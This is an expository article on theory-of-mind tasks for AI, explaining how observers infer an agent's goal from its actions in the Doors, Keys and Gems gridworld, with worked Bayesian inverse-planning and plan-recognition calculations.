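# Theory of mind tasks for AI systems: inferring what another agent wants from its actions

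## What it means to infer a goal from actions

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states, such as wants and beliefs, to oneself and others. Psychologists have tested for it in apes and children since the late 1970s, and AI researchers now test for it in machines. Many tests ask about characters in a story, while others show only behaviour. For example, an agent stands in a small maze. A red gem lies a few steps away with nothing blocking it, while a blue gem and a yellow gem lie behind locked doors. The agent walks past the red gem, crosses the maze and picks up a key. Anyone watching will probably conclude that it wants something behind a door, although it has not yet gone near a door.

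*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses scenes much like this one, from a puzzle called Doors, Keys and Gems in which an agent collects keys and opens doors to reach one of three gems. The maze is a gridworld, which is made of square cells and in which an agent takes one action at a time. The watched agent is the one that moves, and the observer is the person or system that watches it and infers its goal. The trajectory is the sequence of states and actions the observer sees. The watched agent's goal is the outcome it is trying to reach, here holding a particular gem, and its belief is whatever it takes to be true of its world, which may be incomplete or false. Fetching the key is only a means to the goal, and much of the task's difficulty comes from having to infer the goal from such intermediate steps.

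Premack and Woodruff (1978), whose paper on chimpanzees opened the field, called the ability to infer mental states a "theory" because nobody can observe those states directly and because inferring them makes it possible to predict what others will do. The same action can also serve different goals, so an observer needs to consider the situation to tell them apart. *Flexible Goal Attribution in Early Mindreading* (Michael and Christensen, 2016) gives the example of a hand reaching for a tap. If the water is off, the person probably wants to turn it on; if it is running, the person probably wants to turn it off or adjust the flow.

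To infer a goal from an agent's movements and situation, an observer needs an assumption about how agents behave. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) takes this assumption from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called it the principle of rationality: agents tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given their beliefs. An agent that wanted the red gem would have walked to it, so the detour for the key suggests that the agent wants the blue or the yellow gem. This inference also assumes that the agent knew the red gem was there, since an agent that had not noticed it would also have walked past it. In the simplest form of the task, the agent sees the whole maze, so its beliefs match the world and only its goal is unknown.

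Observers are rarely certain of an agent's goal, so researchers express the inference in probabilities. The prior is the probability of each goal before the observer sees any action. If the observer has no reason to favour a colour, the prior is one third for each gem. The likelihood is how probable the observed actions would be if the agent were pursuing a given goal. Fetching the key is likely if the agent wants the blue or yellow gem, and unlikely if it wants the red one. The posterior is the probability of each goal after the observer weights the prior by the likelihood. Once the agent fetches the key, the probability of red falls to nearly zero, and the probabilities of blue and yellow rise, equally if the key is equally useful for both. Red stays slightly above zero because real agents wander and make mistakes. An action that is equally likely under every goal, such as walking down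 the only corridor out of the starting room, doesn't change the probabilities.

Inferring a goal from actions is inverse planning. The observer reverses the planner's task of working out actions from a goal, and asks which goal would have led a planner to the observed actions. Baker and his co-authors note that this is harder than planning because several combinations of mental states can usually explain the same few actions.

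### The false-belief story

In the best-known test of theory of mind, a child predicts an action from mental states rather than inferring a goal from actions. In the version Leslie (2000) describes, Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is gone, Ann moves the marble to a box. The child must predict where Sally will look when she comes back. Leslie points out that the correct answer, the basket, depends on both Sally's desire for the marble and her now false belief about where it is. A child who considers only where the marble really is will say the box.

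According to Bloom and German (2000), Wimmer and Perner devised the false-belief task in 1983 for preschool and school-age children. Baron-Cohen and colleagues simplified it two years later so that children with autism could take it. Michael and Christensen report that children tend not to pass the spoken version until about four and a half. Studies that use implicit measures, which require no spoken answer, have found sensitivity to false beliefs in the second year and perhaps earlier. Researchers still dispute whether those infants represent beliefs or have only learned regularities in how people behave.

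In the Sally story, the narrator supplies nearly all the evidence. The child hears what Sally did with the marble and what happened while she was away, then uses her state of mind to predict her next move. The observer of the maze sees the moves and must infer the state of mind behind them. This requires working out what the moves would achieve, including which door a key could open, what lies beyond it, and how long the other routes are. The test therefore partly measures planning skill, and an observer may fail because it has misread the maze rather than because it cannot reason about goals. Story tests make other demands, and Bloom and German list following two characters through a narrative and remembering both where the object was and where it is now. If the story is well known, a system trained on text may also have seen the answer before.

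The answers also differ in form. The only correct answer about Sally is that she will look in the basket. After the agent picks up the key, the best answer may be that it is equally likely to want either of two gems, and its next few steps will change those odds. An observer who is certain at that point that the agent wants the blue gem is overconfident, even if the guess turns out to be right.

### Where the task comes from

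Premack and Woodruff's original experiment was closer to the maze than to the Sally story. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas that were overhead, outside the bars or behind a box. The trainer froze the last few seconds of each tape, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid influencing her. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on one problem, in which the man had to remove heavy cement blocks from the box first. In one of a later set of problems, an actor struggled with the bars and padlock of a locked cage, and Sarah chose the photograph of a key. When the choices for each problem were more alike, such as an intact, a twisted and a broken key, she made one error in twelve trials.

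Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah had recognised what the actor was trying to do, but they took other explanations seriously. She could not have been matching objects by appearance, since a key looks nothing like a man gripping bars. She might have been completing a familiar sequence, having watched her trainers every day for years, or choosing what she would have done herself. To test this last explanation, they reshot the banana problems with two actors and offered photographs of mishaps alongside the solutions. Sarah chose the solution eight times out of eight for Keith, her favourite trainer, but only twice in eight for a man she showed no affection for. Her choices clearly depended on who the actor was, but a choice that expresses what she would like to see happen is weak evidence of what she thought the man wanted. They granted that their first experiment could not settle the question.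 Twenty years later, Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, judged that research on apes had made no substantial progress on it. Call (2001) still found the answer elusive, since chimpanzees know more about seeing than simple cue-following would explain but may not understand what others have in mind.

Work with human infants went faster, partly because researchers can measure how long an infant looks at an event instead of asking for an answer. In one design, the infant repeatedly sees an actor reach for one of two toys, and the experimenter then swaps the toys' positions. Nine-month-olds look longer when the actor reaches to the same place for the other toy than when she reaches to the new place for the same toy, as if they had expected her to want the same toy again. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely and colleagues (1995) found that one-year-olds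 could identify an agent's goal from where its movements ended and judge whether those movements were a rational way of getting there. Baker and colleagues sum up this work by saying that infants who know any two of the environment, the action and the goal can infer the third.

Children learn to infer goals from preparatory actions later than from direct ones. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) recounts that toddlers and older infants who see someone open a box with a toy inside infer that the person wants the toy. Younger infants do not, although at five to ten months they can already infer the goal of a direct reach. Fetching a key to get a gem has the same structure as opening the box to get the toy, but with more steps.

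AI researchers first studied this problem as plan recognition. Systems from the 1970s and 1980s represented plans in logic and searched for those that would explain the observed actions. Logic alone can rule out plans that don't fit, but it can't rank the plans that remain. Later systems added probabilities, which the designer had to supply or estimate from a large record of past behaviour. In 2009 and 2010, Ramírez and Geffner instead used an ordinary planning program to work out what an agent with each goal would do. In their method, a goal becomes less probable the more the observed behaviour departs from a good plan for it.

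Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell set out in 2000, is the problem of finding a reward function under which the observed behaviour makes sense. A reward function assigns a value to each state of the world, and a single goal is the special case in which one outcome carries all the reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that most inverse reinforcement learning methods take too much computation, because they must solve the whole decision problem separately for every candidate goal.

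In Baker and his co-authors' view, these programs lacked any comparison with human judgement. The same three researchers had sketched a probabilistic account in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), and in 2009 they tested one in detail. Sixteen people watched a dot, described to them as an alien, move across a grid of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three marked places, A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, and in some versions it had a gap. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. One comparison closely resembles the scene with the gem. When the wall was solid and the alien went round it, people thought A and B about equally likely. When the alien took the same path even though a gap in the wall offered a short cut to B, they rated B less likely.

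The researchers compared people's ratings with several inverse-planning models and with a crude rule that picks whichever object the agent's last step brought it towards. The best model, which assumed that agents occasionally change their goals, correlated with the ratings at 0.97, the crude rule at 0.96, and a model that held the agent to one fixed goal at 0.82. These figures alone give little reason to think that people reason about plans. The evidence that they do comes from a small group of trials in which the latest steps fitted A and B equally well but the alien had earlier ignored the gap. In those trials, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the crude rule, which doesn't take earlier steps into account, rated them almost equal. A test of this kind therefore needs scenes in which the two methods give different answers, because a high average score over ordinary paths does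 little to show which one an observer is using.

### Why AI researchers want the ability

One practical reason to infer goals from actions is that people's plans sometimes fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a finding that 18-month-olds will help an adult after seeing the adult try and fail, and they want machines that can do the same. Suppose someone is trying to reach one of several gems, but uses their only key on the wrong door and gets stuck. An assistant that infers the goal from the outcome will conclude that the person wanted to be where they are. An assistant that considers what the person was trying to do can still infer which gem they wanted, and may be able to warn them before they use the key.

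Coordination is another reason to infer goals. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) surveys work on robots that share a task, language-model agents that play cooperative games, and self-driving cars that must anticipate other road users. Ordinary pattern recognition can extrapolate a pedestrian's path from thousands of similar ones, but it cannot explain why the pedestrian is walking that way. Cuzzolin expects it to do worst in rare situations, where similar paths are scarce. He leaves open how a machine that learns about minds from observation would overcome the same scarcity.

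The third reason concerns AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on what people value. People reveal much of what they want only through their actions, and they act imperfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system which learns values from behaviour must not treat a failure to reach a goal as a sign that the person never wanted it. Someone who keeps missing their own deadlines may care a great deal about the work. The researchers also warn that a helper acting on its guess about a person's goal can erode that person's autonomy, so they ask that such systems get the willing consent of the people they help. They think it highly likely that governments, militaries and the security industry will use mature versions for surveillance and manipulation, where the person watched has no chance to correct the inference.

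## The Doors, Keys and Gems puzzle and how its scenes are designed

In Doors, Keys and Gems, an agent moves one square at a time through a maze whose layout it can see in full. Walls and locked doors block its way. In the version most recent studies use, a key opens only a door of its own colour and disappears after use. Three or four gems lie in the maze, some in the open and some behind one or more doors, and the agent wants one particular gem. The observer knows the rules and sees the same maze, but doesn't know which gem the agent wants.

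In the simpler version of the puzzle that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues introduced in 2020, each key could unlock one door, once, and the rules didn't mention the key's colour. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) matched keys to doors by colour, and later studies have mostly kept that rule.

### What the rules do for the test

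The agent collects keys only so that it can open doors later. Without doors and keys, the task would be close to the one Baker and colleagues gave people in 2009, in which a crude rule about the agent's latest step did nearly as well as a model of planning. With them, the agent often has to walk away from the gem it wants. The crude rule then gives the wrong answer, so it is easier to distinguish from reasoning about plans.

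Each key works only once, so an agent that collects two probably means to go through two doors. If keys were reusable, one might be enough for both. Single use also makes some mistakes permanent. An agent that wastes its only key may never reach its gem, while a wrong turn in an open grid only adds a few steps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose this puzzle for their experiments on failed plans because it allows such failures.

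Colour matching lets the designer control how much picking up a key reveals about the agent's goal. If only one gem is behind a red door, picking up a red key almost reveals the goal. If three of the four gems are behind red doors, the same action rules out only one gem. Limiting each agent to one gem keeps the observer's answer simple, with one probability for each gem and a total of one. The limit also means the puzzle can't show how much the agent wants its gem or what it would give up to get it.

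The original version has three goals and about 100,000 states. A state is one complete arrangement of the world, including where the agent stands, which keys it holds and which doors are open. Each object that can be moved or opened multiplies the number of states. For illustration, a maze with fifty open squares has fifty states if only the agent's position can change. Adding a total of eleven keys, doors and gems, each with two possible conditions, raises that to 50 × 2¹¹, or 102,400. A person can still understand such a maze at a glance, but a program that works out the best move in every state in advance has a lot to compute.

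Researchers write the rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for objects, actions, and each action's preconditions and effects. The precondition for unlocking a door is that the agent holds a suitable key, and the effects are that the door opens and the key is used up. A designer can therefore change one rule without changing the rest of the world.

### Laying out a scene

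The hardest choice is where to put the gems. If each lies in a different direction from the agent's starting point, the first few steps reveal the goal and the rest of the scene adds little. If they all lie at the end of one corridor, the observer learns nothing about the goal until the last moment. A good scene starts with moves that fit several goals, followed by a few that help distinguish between them. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' scenes, the agent first picks up a key that could help it reach any of the three gems, then walks past the door to the red gem, and finally opens the first of the doors guarding the blue one.

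*Worst-case distinctiveness*, a measure from research on arranging environments to make goals easier or harder to recognise, is the largest number of steps an agent can take before it reveals its goal. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) computes it by tracing the agent's path to each goal and counting the opening actions that all the paths share. This count gives the length of the ambiguous stretch when there are only two gems, but it can mislead with three or more because it stops as soon as one path branches off. For example, a scene that rules out red at the third step but leaves blue and yellow tied until the fifteenth would score only three. A designer would do better to count the shared steps for each pair of gems.

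Some scenes should stay ambiguous to the end. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, included problems in which the evidence fits several gems equally well, so even a perfect observer could not be certain which gem is the true goal. Including such scenes lets a test penalise overconfidence that would go unnoticed if every scene were solvable.

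The designer must also decide when to pause the animation and ask for a judgement. In their pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked every six steps. A fixed interval prevents the designer's expectations from influencing the timing, but many pauses come when nothing has changed. Later studies mostly used hand-picked moments, with four or five per scene in the two-player version of 2023. Hand-picked pauses can capture judgements just before and just after an informative move. However, if an observer's judgement changes at a point the designer did not expect, the change will appear to have happened at the next pause.

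Most studies offer three or four gems. With three, a random guess is right a third of the time, or half the time once the agent's actions have ruled out one gem. A fourth gem lowers those odds and leaves room for more than one round of elimination. Each extra gem also gives the observer another set of routes to consider, so a scene with many gems may test patience more than the ability to infer goals.

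Each scene also needs a sequence of moves for the agent. For their accuracy tests, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated efficient trajectories with a standard search algorithm and inefficient ones with the same kind of short-sighted planner that their inference method assumes. They recognised that this favours their method, and also tested it on trajectories from other kinds of agent and from five people, who supplied thirty trajectories each. The two-player study of 2023 used automatically planned routes, edited by hand to make the goals more ambiguous.

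### Four kinds of trajectory

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) designed sixteen scenes of four kinds for *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, to cover both efficient plans and plans that go wrong.

- In an *optimal* trajectory, the agent takes an efficient route to its gem. These scenes serve as a control.
- In an *irreversibly failed* one, the agent uses up every key it can reach and locks itself out. In one example, it wants the red gem, which lies behind two doors. It spends its key on the nearer door without first collecting the other two keys, walks up to the second door and is stuck.
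- In a *slipped and corrected* one, the agent takes a few false steps and then returns to its course. The plan was sound but the execution was not.
- In a *short-sighted* one, the agent heads for its gem without the keys it needs and has to backtrack to fetch them. The plan itself was at fault, but the agent can still recover.

The last two are easy to confuse because the agent turns round in both. Alanqary and colleagues separated them by how far the agent goes before turning back. They compare the agent to someone who leaves the house without their keys. A person who turns back after one step might have made a slip, but one who gets as far as the bus stop probably forgot to plan for the keys. An observer trying to infer the goal can ignore a slip as noise, whereas a badly planned route is still evidence of what the agent wanted.

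For the short-sighted scenes, Alanqary and colleagues assumed that the agent, when planning, judges its progress by the walking distance to the gem through the maze and ignores the doors. It therefore heads for a gem that looks close and notices the locked door too late. To check the design, they asked participants after the last two scenes whether the agent had made a mistake. When it had, 81% noticed, and nobody reported a mistake when it had not.

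### Variations on the puzzle

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) added two or three closed boxes to each of eighteen scenes to bring in beliefs as well as goals. Each box is empty or holds one key. The player knows what is in each box, but the observer has to infer it from the player's actions. In one scene, the player picks up a red key, which is needed only for the circular gem. The player also needs a blue key to reach that gem, but walks past box 1. A player who knew box 1 held a blue key would have stopped there, so the blue key must be somewhere else.

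The boxes greatly increase the number of possibilities. If keys come in two colours, each box can be empty or hold a key of either colour, which gives 27 ways to fill three boxes and 108 combinations of contents and gem. But because the player's beliefs are always correct, the observer doesn't have to track them separately from the facts. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption in twenty new scenes, where the player may not know where the keys are or may be confidently wrong. When this player walks past a box, the observer learns only that the player doesn't expect a useful key in it. Some scenes share a map but have different trajectories. An observer that judges the player's beliefs from the layout alone will give the same answer for both, so these pairs isolate what the observer learns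 from the actions.

The 2023 version adds language and cooperation by having a human and a robot work together to get one gem for the human. They can hand each other keys when they stand on neighbouring squares, but the robot may not pick up gems. Either player can wait, which is penalized 60% as much as any other action. Ying and colleagues built six mazes and twenty scenes, each of which opens with an instruction, such as a request for the blue key. They showed the same animations to one group of people with the instruction and to another without it, to isolate what the words add to the actions.

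In the 2024 study of instructions, the observer becomes an assistant that must infer the human's goal in order to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grouped their thirty problems by what the instruction leaves unspecified. The human may ask for a red key when there are three, say "this" door when two are equally near, or mention one key when two are needed. They allowed only one instruction per problem because more would have made the goal obvious.

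Another way to vary the puzzle is to change what keys do. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses three sets of sixteen scenes, each set with its own rule. In one set a door takes two keys of its colour, in another a key can open every door of its colour, and in the third a key opens a door of a different colour. Each scene is paired with one that has the same pictures but follows the ordinary rule, so any difference between an observer's answers to the two must come from the written rule.

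In one pair of scenes, the agent takes a few steps up and turns right, towards a blue key in the top right corner. Under the ordinary rule it is probably after gem B, because for any of the other three gems it would have gone to the nearer blue keys on the left. If keys are reusable, however, the key on the right opens both of the blue doors on the way to gem A, so A becomes about as likely as B. An observer that has learned from ordinary scenes what such a move usually means will miss this change. Reusable keys also make counting keys pointless, while a rule that lets keys open doors of another colour will mislead an observer that only matches keys to doors of the same colour.

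In the Room Design Game from *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026), fruits lie behind doors, and each door opens with one of several keys that look the same. A designer who knows which key fits which door places the keys on trays around the room. The user isn't told the pairing and has to guess it from where the keys are, so they infer the designer's intentions from an arrangement of objects, without any movements to watch.

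*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) replaces the maze with an obstacle course described in words. The gold trophy is behind two doors, the silver is behind one and the bronze is in the open. Any key fits any lock, but only once. Alice picks up two keys, so she probably wants gold. This version needs no spatial reasoning, so an observer that passes it but fails on the maze may have trouble with the map rather than with the idea of a goal. Another scene uses coloured keys and includes a stated rule that players lose points for keys they don't need. Without such a rule, a spare key would be weak evidence, because players would lose almost nothing by collecting it.

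*Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) keeps the maze but gives it to language models as text, with a grid of letters and a list of coordinates. One example lists 59 wall squares. The model doesn't have to read a picture, but it does have to work out from the coordinates which routes are open. Before attributing a failure to poor reasoning about goals, a designer also has to rule out that the model misunderstood the layout.

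### How it compares with other test worlds

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used three other worlds in 2020. In Taxi, a driver carries a passenger from one place to another on a small grid. In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks into a tower that spells one of five English words. In Intrusion Detection, an attacker carries out one of twenty sets of attacks on up to ten servers. The table gives each world's size and roughly how soon the agent's actions reveal the goal. The last three columns show the average probability that a version of Ramírez and Geffner's planning method assigned to the true goal at three points along efficient trajectories.

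| World | Goals | States | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Doors, Keys and Gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Block Words | 5 | about 10⁵ | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Intrusion Detection is the largest world, but its goals are the easiest to infer by the halfway point because the attacks themselves soon reveal them. Planning over its huge number of states requires a lot of computation, which makes it a good test of whether a method can cope with scale. It is less suitable for comparing machines with ordinary people, who have few intuitions about attacks on servers. In Taxi, the observer learns almost nothing about the goal in the first half, probably because the driver has to fetch the passenger whatever the destination. Doors, Keys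 and Gems lies between them, with evidence about the goal building up over most of the scene.

Block Words can test confusion about the goal itself, which the gem puzzle can't. An agent that means to spell "pear" may stack "paer" and then correct it. Nobody mixes up a red gem and a blue one in this way, so Alanqary and colleagues left mistaken goals out of their maze scenes. But an agent in Block Words can always take a tower apart, so no mistake is final. The bad plans in their Block Words scenes also took only one or two actions to undo, and they suspect this made the plans hard to distinguish from slips.

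A newer world called Construction has more possible goals. In the version that *MindZero* (2026) uses, an agent walks around obstacles, picks up a coloured block and carries it towards another, and the observer must say which two blocks the agent wants to join. Ten blocks would allow 45 pairs. The observer learns the first block when the agent picks it up, and can gradually infer the second from the direction the agent walks. The agent never needs a tool that is not part of the goal, so an observer can do well without understanding preparatory steps.

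The astronaut task, which Jara-Ettinger and colleagues published in 2016, is about how much an agent wants something. An astronaut crosses patches of coloured terrain on the way to a space station and may pick up care packages. The observer has to infer how tiring each terrain is and how much each package is worth. Crossing difficult terrain to reach a package suggests that the package is valuable, while taking a longer route around a terrain suggests that it is hard to cross. In the gem puzzle every step usually takes the same effort, so this trade-off doesn't arise. But the astronaut has no doors to unlock, so the task doesn't involve preparing for a later step. Neither does the food-truck task, in which a student looks for lunch without being able to see every truck, and the observer infers the student's beliefs as well as preferences.

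These worlds cover only a small part of what psychologists mean by theory of mind. To widen the range, *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) reviews 21 tasks from research on humans and animals as candidates for a single gridworld test suite, which was still being built when the paper was written. Only four of the 21 are about intentions. The closest to the gem puzzle is probably rational imitation, in which a child sees someone switch on a light with their head. If the person's hands were full, the child can infer that the goal was to turn on the light and use a hand instead. The other tasks concern preferences, perception, knowledge, beliefs and deception, except for two that fit none of these groups. Michelson and colleagues left out emotions and non-literal language, which they thought were too hard to translate into a simple grid.

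The worked example is competitive feeding, a test for chimpanzees. A subordinate animal watches an experimenter hide food and sometimes move it, while a dominant rival behind a door may or may not be able to see. The subordinate should go for the food more readily when the rival doesn't know where it is. In the gridworld, the food is a green circle that vanishes under a green square, and doors can be open, opaque or transparent. This version doesn't match the original exactly, because the chimpanzee could still see the food after the experimenter hid it, while the artificial agent has to remember where it went and might fail because it forgot.

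The animal tasks have a long history of controls, which many gem scenes lack. The original experiment compared rivals that had seen the food moved with rivals that had not. Critics still argued that an animal could succeed without any idea of what its rival knew, so Michelson and colleagues planned another version with several lanes and nine conditions in random order, so that no single simple strategy would work throughout. The closest equivalent in the gem puzzle is the twin scenes with changed key rules. The animal task also requires the subject to act on its inference and compete for the food, whereas the observer of the basic gem puzzle only has to watch and answer.

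## Computing how likely each goal is

An observer of the gem puzzle starts with a probability for each gem and revises it after every move using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. In the form Baker and colleagues use, a goal's revised probability, or posterior, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted as this one did.

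If the agent chooses each action from its goal and its current state alone, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of the single actions. Write g for a goal, a₁ to aₜ for the actions, and s₁ to sₜ for the states in which the agent took them. Then

P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₜ | sₜ, g)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer works out the right-hand side for every gem and divides each result by the total, so that the posteriors add up to one. With three gems the arithmetic is trivial. Nearly all the work goes into finding the action probabilities, and these depend on how the observer thinks agents choose.

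### The Boltzmann-rational agent

The usual assumption is a Boltzmann-rational agent, which mostly picks the best action and picks worse ones with exponentially falling probability:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β C(s, a, g)) ÷ Σ exp(−β C(s, a′, g))

Here exp(x) is e raised to the power x. C(s, a, g) is the total number of moves the agent needs to reach g from state s if it takes action a now and then follows the shortest route. The sum runs over every action a′ open to the agent in state s. Many papers write Q for −C, which removes the minus signs.

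The parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours lower-cost actions. When β is zero, the agent picks at random, so the observer learns nothing from its moves. As β grows, the agent gets closer to always taking the best action. Only differences in cost matter, so adding ten moves to every option leaves the probabilities unchanged. The value of β depends on the unit of cost, so values from two studies are comparable only if both measure cost the same way. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) calls β a temperature, while *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* calls it an inverse temperature. The second name fits better, because a higher temperature means more random choices and so a lower β.

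### Three gems and one key

Suppose the agent stands in a corridor and can step left or right. The red gem is in the open, four steps to the right. A key to the left opens either of two doors, one in front of the blue gem and the other in front of the yellow. The priors are equal and β is 1.

An agent that wants the red gem can reach it in four moves. If it steps left first, it is then five moves away, so the wrong step adds two moves and brings the total to six. The probability that it steps left is e⁻⁶ ÷ (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or about 0.12. For an agent that wants the blue or yellow gem, left is the correct direction, and the probability is 0.88 regardless of the gem's distance.

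When the agent steps left, multiplying each prior of one third by these figures gives 0.04 for red and 0.29 each for blue and yellow. Dividing by the total gives posteriors of about 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. After a second step left, they are 0.01, 0.50 and 0.50. Each step left multiplies the odds of red against blue by e⁻² (about 0.14). A step back to the right multiplies them by e², so a step left followed by a step right returns all three probabilities to one third. The formula treats each step as a separate choice, so it does not count the reversal itself as evidence.

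Further steps towards the key are equally likely under both goals, so only the choice of door separates blue from yellow. If the doors lie in opposite directions and a wrong step again adds two moves, the first step towards the blue gem's door brings the probabilities to about 0.88 for blue and 0.12 for yellow. When the agent then uses its only key on that door, yellow drops to zero, because the yellow gem is now out of reach and the formula treats the number of moves needed to reach it as infinite. This is too strict for agents that waste keys, as planners that look only a few steps ahead sometimes do.

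We can use the same numbers to predict what the agent will do next. After the first step left, the probability that it steps left again is 0.12 times the probability that its goal is red, plus 0.88 times the probability that its goal is one of the other two, which comes to about 0.83.

The table repeats the first step with two other values of β.

| β | Chance of stepping left if the goal is red | Chance if it is blue or yellow | Posterior for red, blue, yellow |
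|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.25, 0.37, 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.06, 0.47, 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.00002, 0.50, 0.50 |

With the parameter at 0.2, the observer expects so much wandering that it needs five steps to the left to learn as much as it would from one step at 1. At 5, a single step to the left reduces the probability that the agent wants red to about 1 in 44,000. If an agent that wanted red stepped left once by mistake, this observer would be almost certain of the wrong goal until the agent turned back.

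Researchers either set β by hand or choose the value that best reproduces people's answers. Baker and colleagues fitted β to people's answers and got values from 0.5 to 5. In their first experiment, the model that assumed one fixed goal fitted best at 0.5, because it could explain a detour only as noise. The model that let the agent change its goal needed less noise and fitted best at 2. When the researchers told a second group of participants that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go, the best value for that model fell to 0.5, though the second task was also harder. A fitted β is therefore a poor measure of how rational people think agents are, because it also depends on what the rest of the model fails to explain.

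### Recognising plans with a planner

Researchers in classical planning, where the starting state is known and the effects of actions are certain, developed a similar calculation in a different way. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) describes a method that keeps a goal only if at least one of its optimal plans contains the observed actions in the right order. In one example, there are six lettered blocks in a stack, and the agent's goal is to build "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees the agent take T off A, take R off E and pick up T. Each word takes at least fourteen actions to build, but only "tray" can be built in fourteen by a plan that includes those three actions.

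An ordinary planner can test whether a goal fits the observed actions if those observations are turned into extra goals. Each observed action is given a copy that also sets a marker, and the copy can be used only once the previous marker is set. A plan that sets every marker therefore includes the observed actions in order. A goal remains a candidate if requiring all the markers does not raise the minimum cost of reaching it.

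In the three-gem example, this method rules out red after the first step left, since no four-move route to the red gem begins that way. It keeps both blue and yellow but can't rank them. The method assumes a perfectly rational agent and fails when the agent is careless. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner give the example of an agent that wanders across an 11-by-11 grid to one of six goals. Its path doesn't match a shortest route to any of them, so this method would rule out all six.

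Their revised version produces probabilities. For each goal, a planner finds the cost of the best plan that fits the observations and the cost of the best plan that doesn't. Call the first cost minus the second Δ. The likelihood of the observations is then

P(O | g) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(βΔ))

and Bayes' rule does the rest. For red after one step left, the best plan that includes the step takes six moves and the best plan without it takes four. Δ is 2 and the likelihood is 0.12, as before. For blue and yellow, every route to the key includes that step, so no plan avoids it and the likelihood is 1. The posteriors again round to 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. The two methods agree this closely only because the corridor is so simple.

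The second cost, of the plan that does not fit, is needed because the first cost alone can't always distinguish between goals. Suppose three goals lie in a row above the agent, one straight ahead and one to either side, and the agent can't move diagonally. If it steps up, that step lies on a shortest route to all three goals, so the first cost doesn't separate them. But an agent heading for either side goal could have stepped sideways first without lengthening its route, while an agent heading for the middle goal could not. The middle goal is therefore judged more likely.

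The method has a known inaccuracy because it uses only the best plan of each kind and leaves out how many there are. If a goal has four equally good plans and one of them fits the observations, the likelihood should be about a quarter, but the formula gives a half. Ramírez and Geffner consider this reasonable when better plans are much more likely than worse ones and the best plan is unique. In a gridworld, the best plan is often not unique, because an open room offers many shortest routes.

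This method can use any planner, including a fast one that stops at the first plan it finds. It needs two plans per goal, so a test with lettered blocks and twenty possible words takes forty. When Ramírez and Geffner showed half of the agent's actions, an optimal planner took 1,423 seconds on average and always ranked the true word first or tied for first. The fast planner took 53 seconds but ranked the true word first or tied for first only 54% of the time. On a grid where the agent carries keys between cells, including some locked cells, the optimal planner took 203 seconds and the fast one 9, and both were always right. The grid tests had five to ten candidate goals. Their results are encouraging for using rough plans in the gem puzzle, although the agents in the tests followed optimal plans.

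Versions of this approach are still in use. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) traces the whole cost-based tradition to the assumption that near-optimal behaviour is evidence of intent. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, apply the Boltzmann formula to tasks made of subtasks, such as making soup. They point out that if no soup recipe mentions plates, an existing yes-or-no method rules out soup as the goal as soon as the cook picks up a plate, whereas with probabilities one stray action only makes soup less likely.

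### Inverse reinforcement learning and the cost of solving everything

The Boltzmann formula also links goal inference to inverse reinforcement learning, where an agent that wants a gem has a reward function that rewards it only for holding that gem. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning puts a prior on reward functions and computes a posterior from the agent's actions. If the candidate reward functions are one for each gem, this is the same calculation as above.

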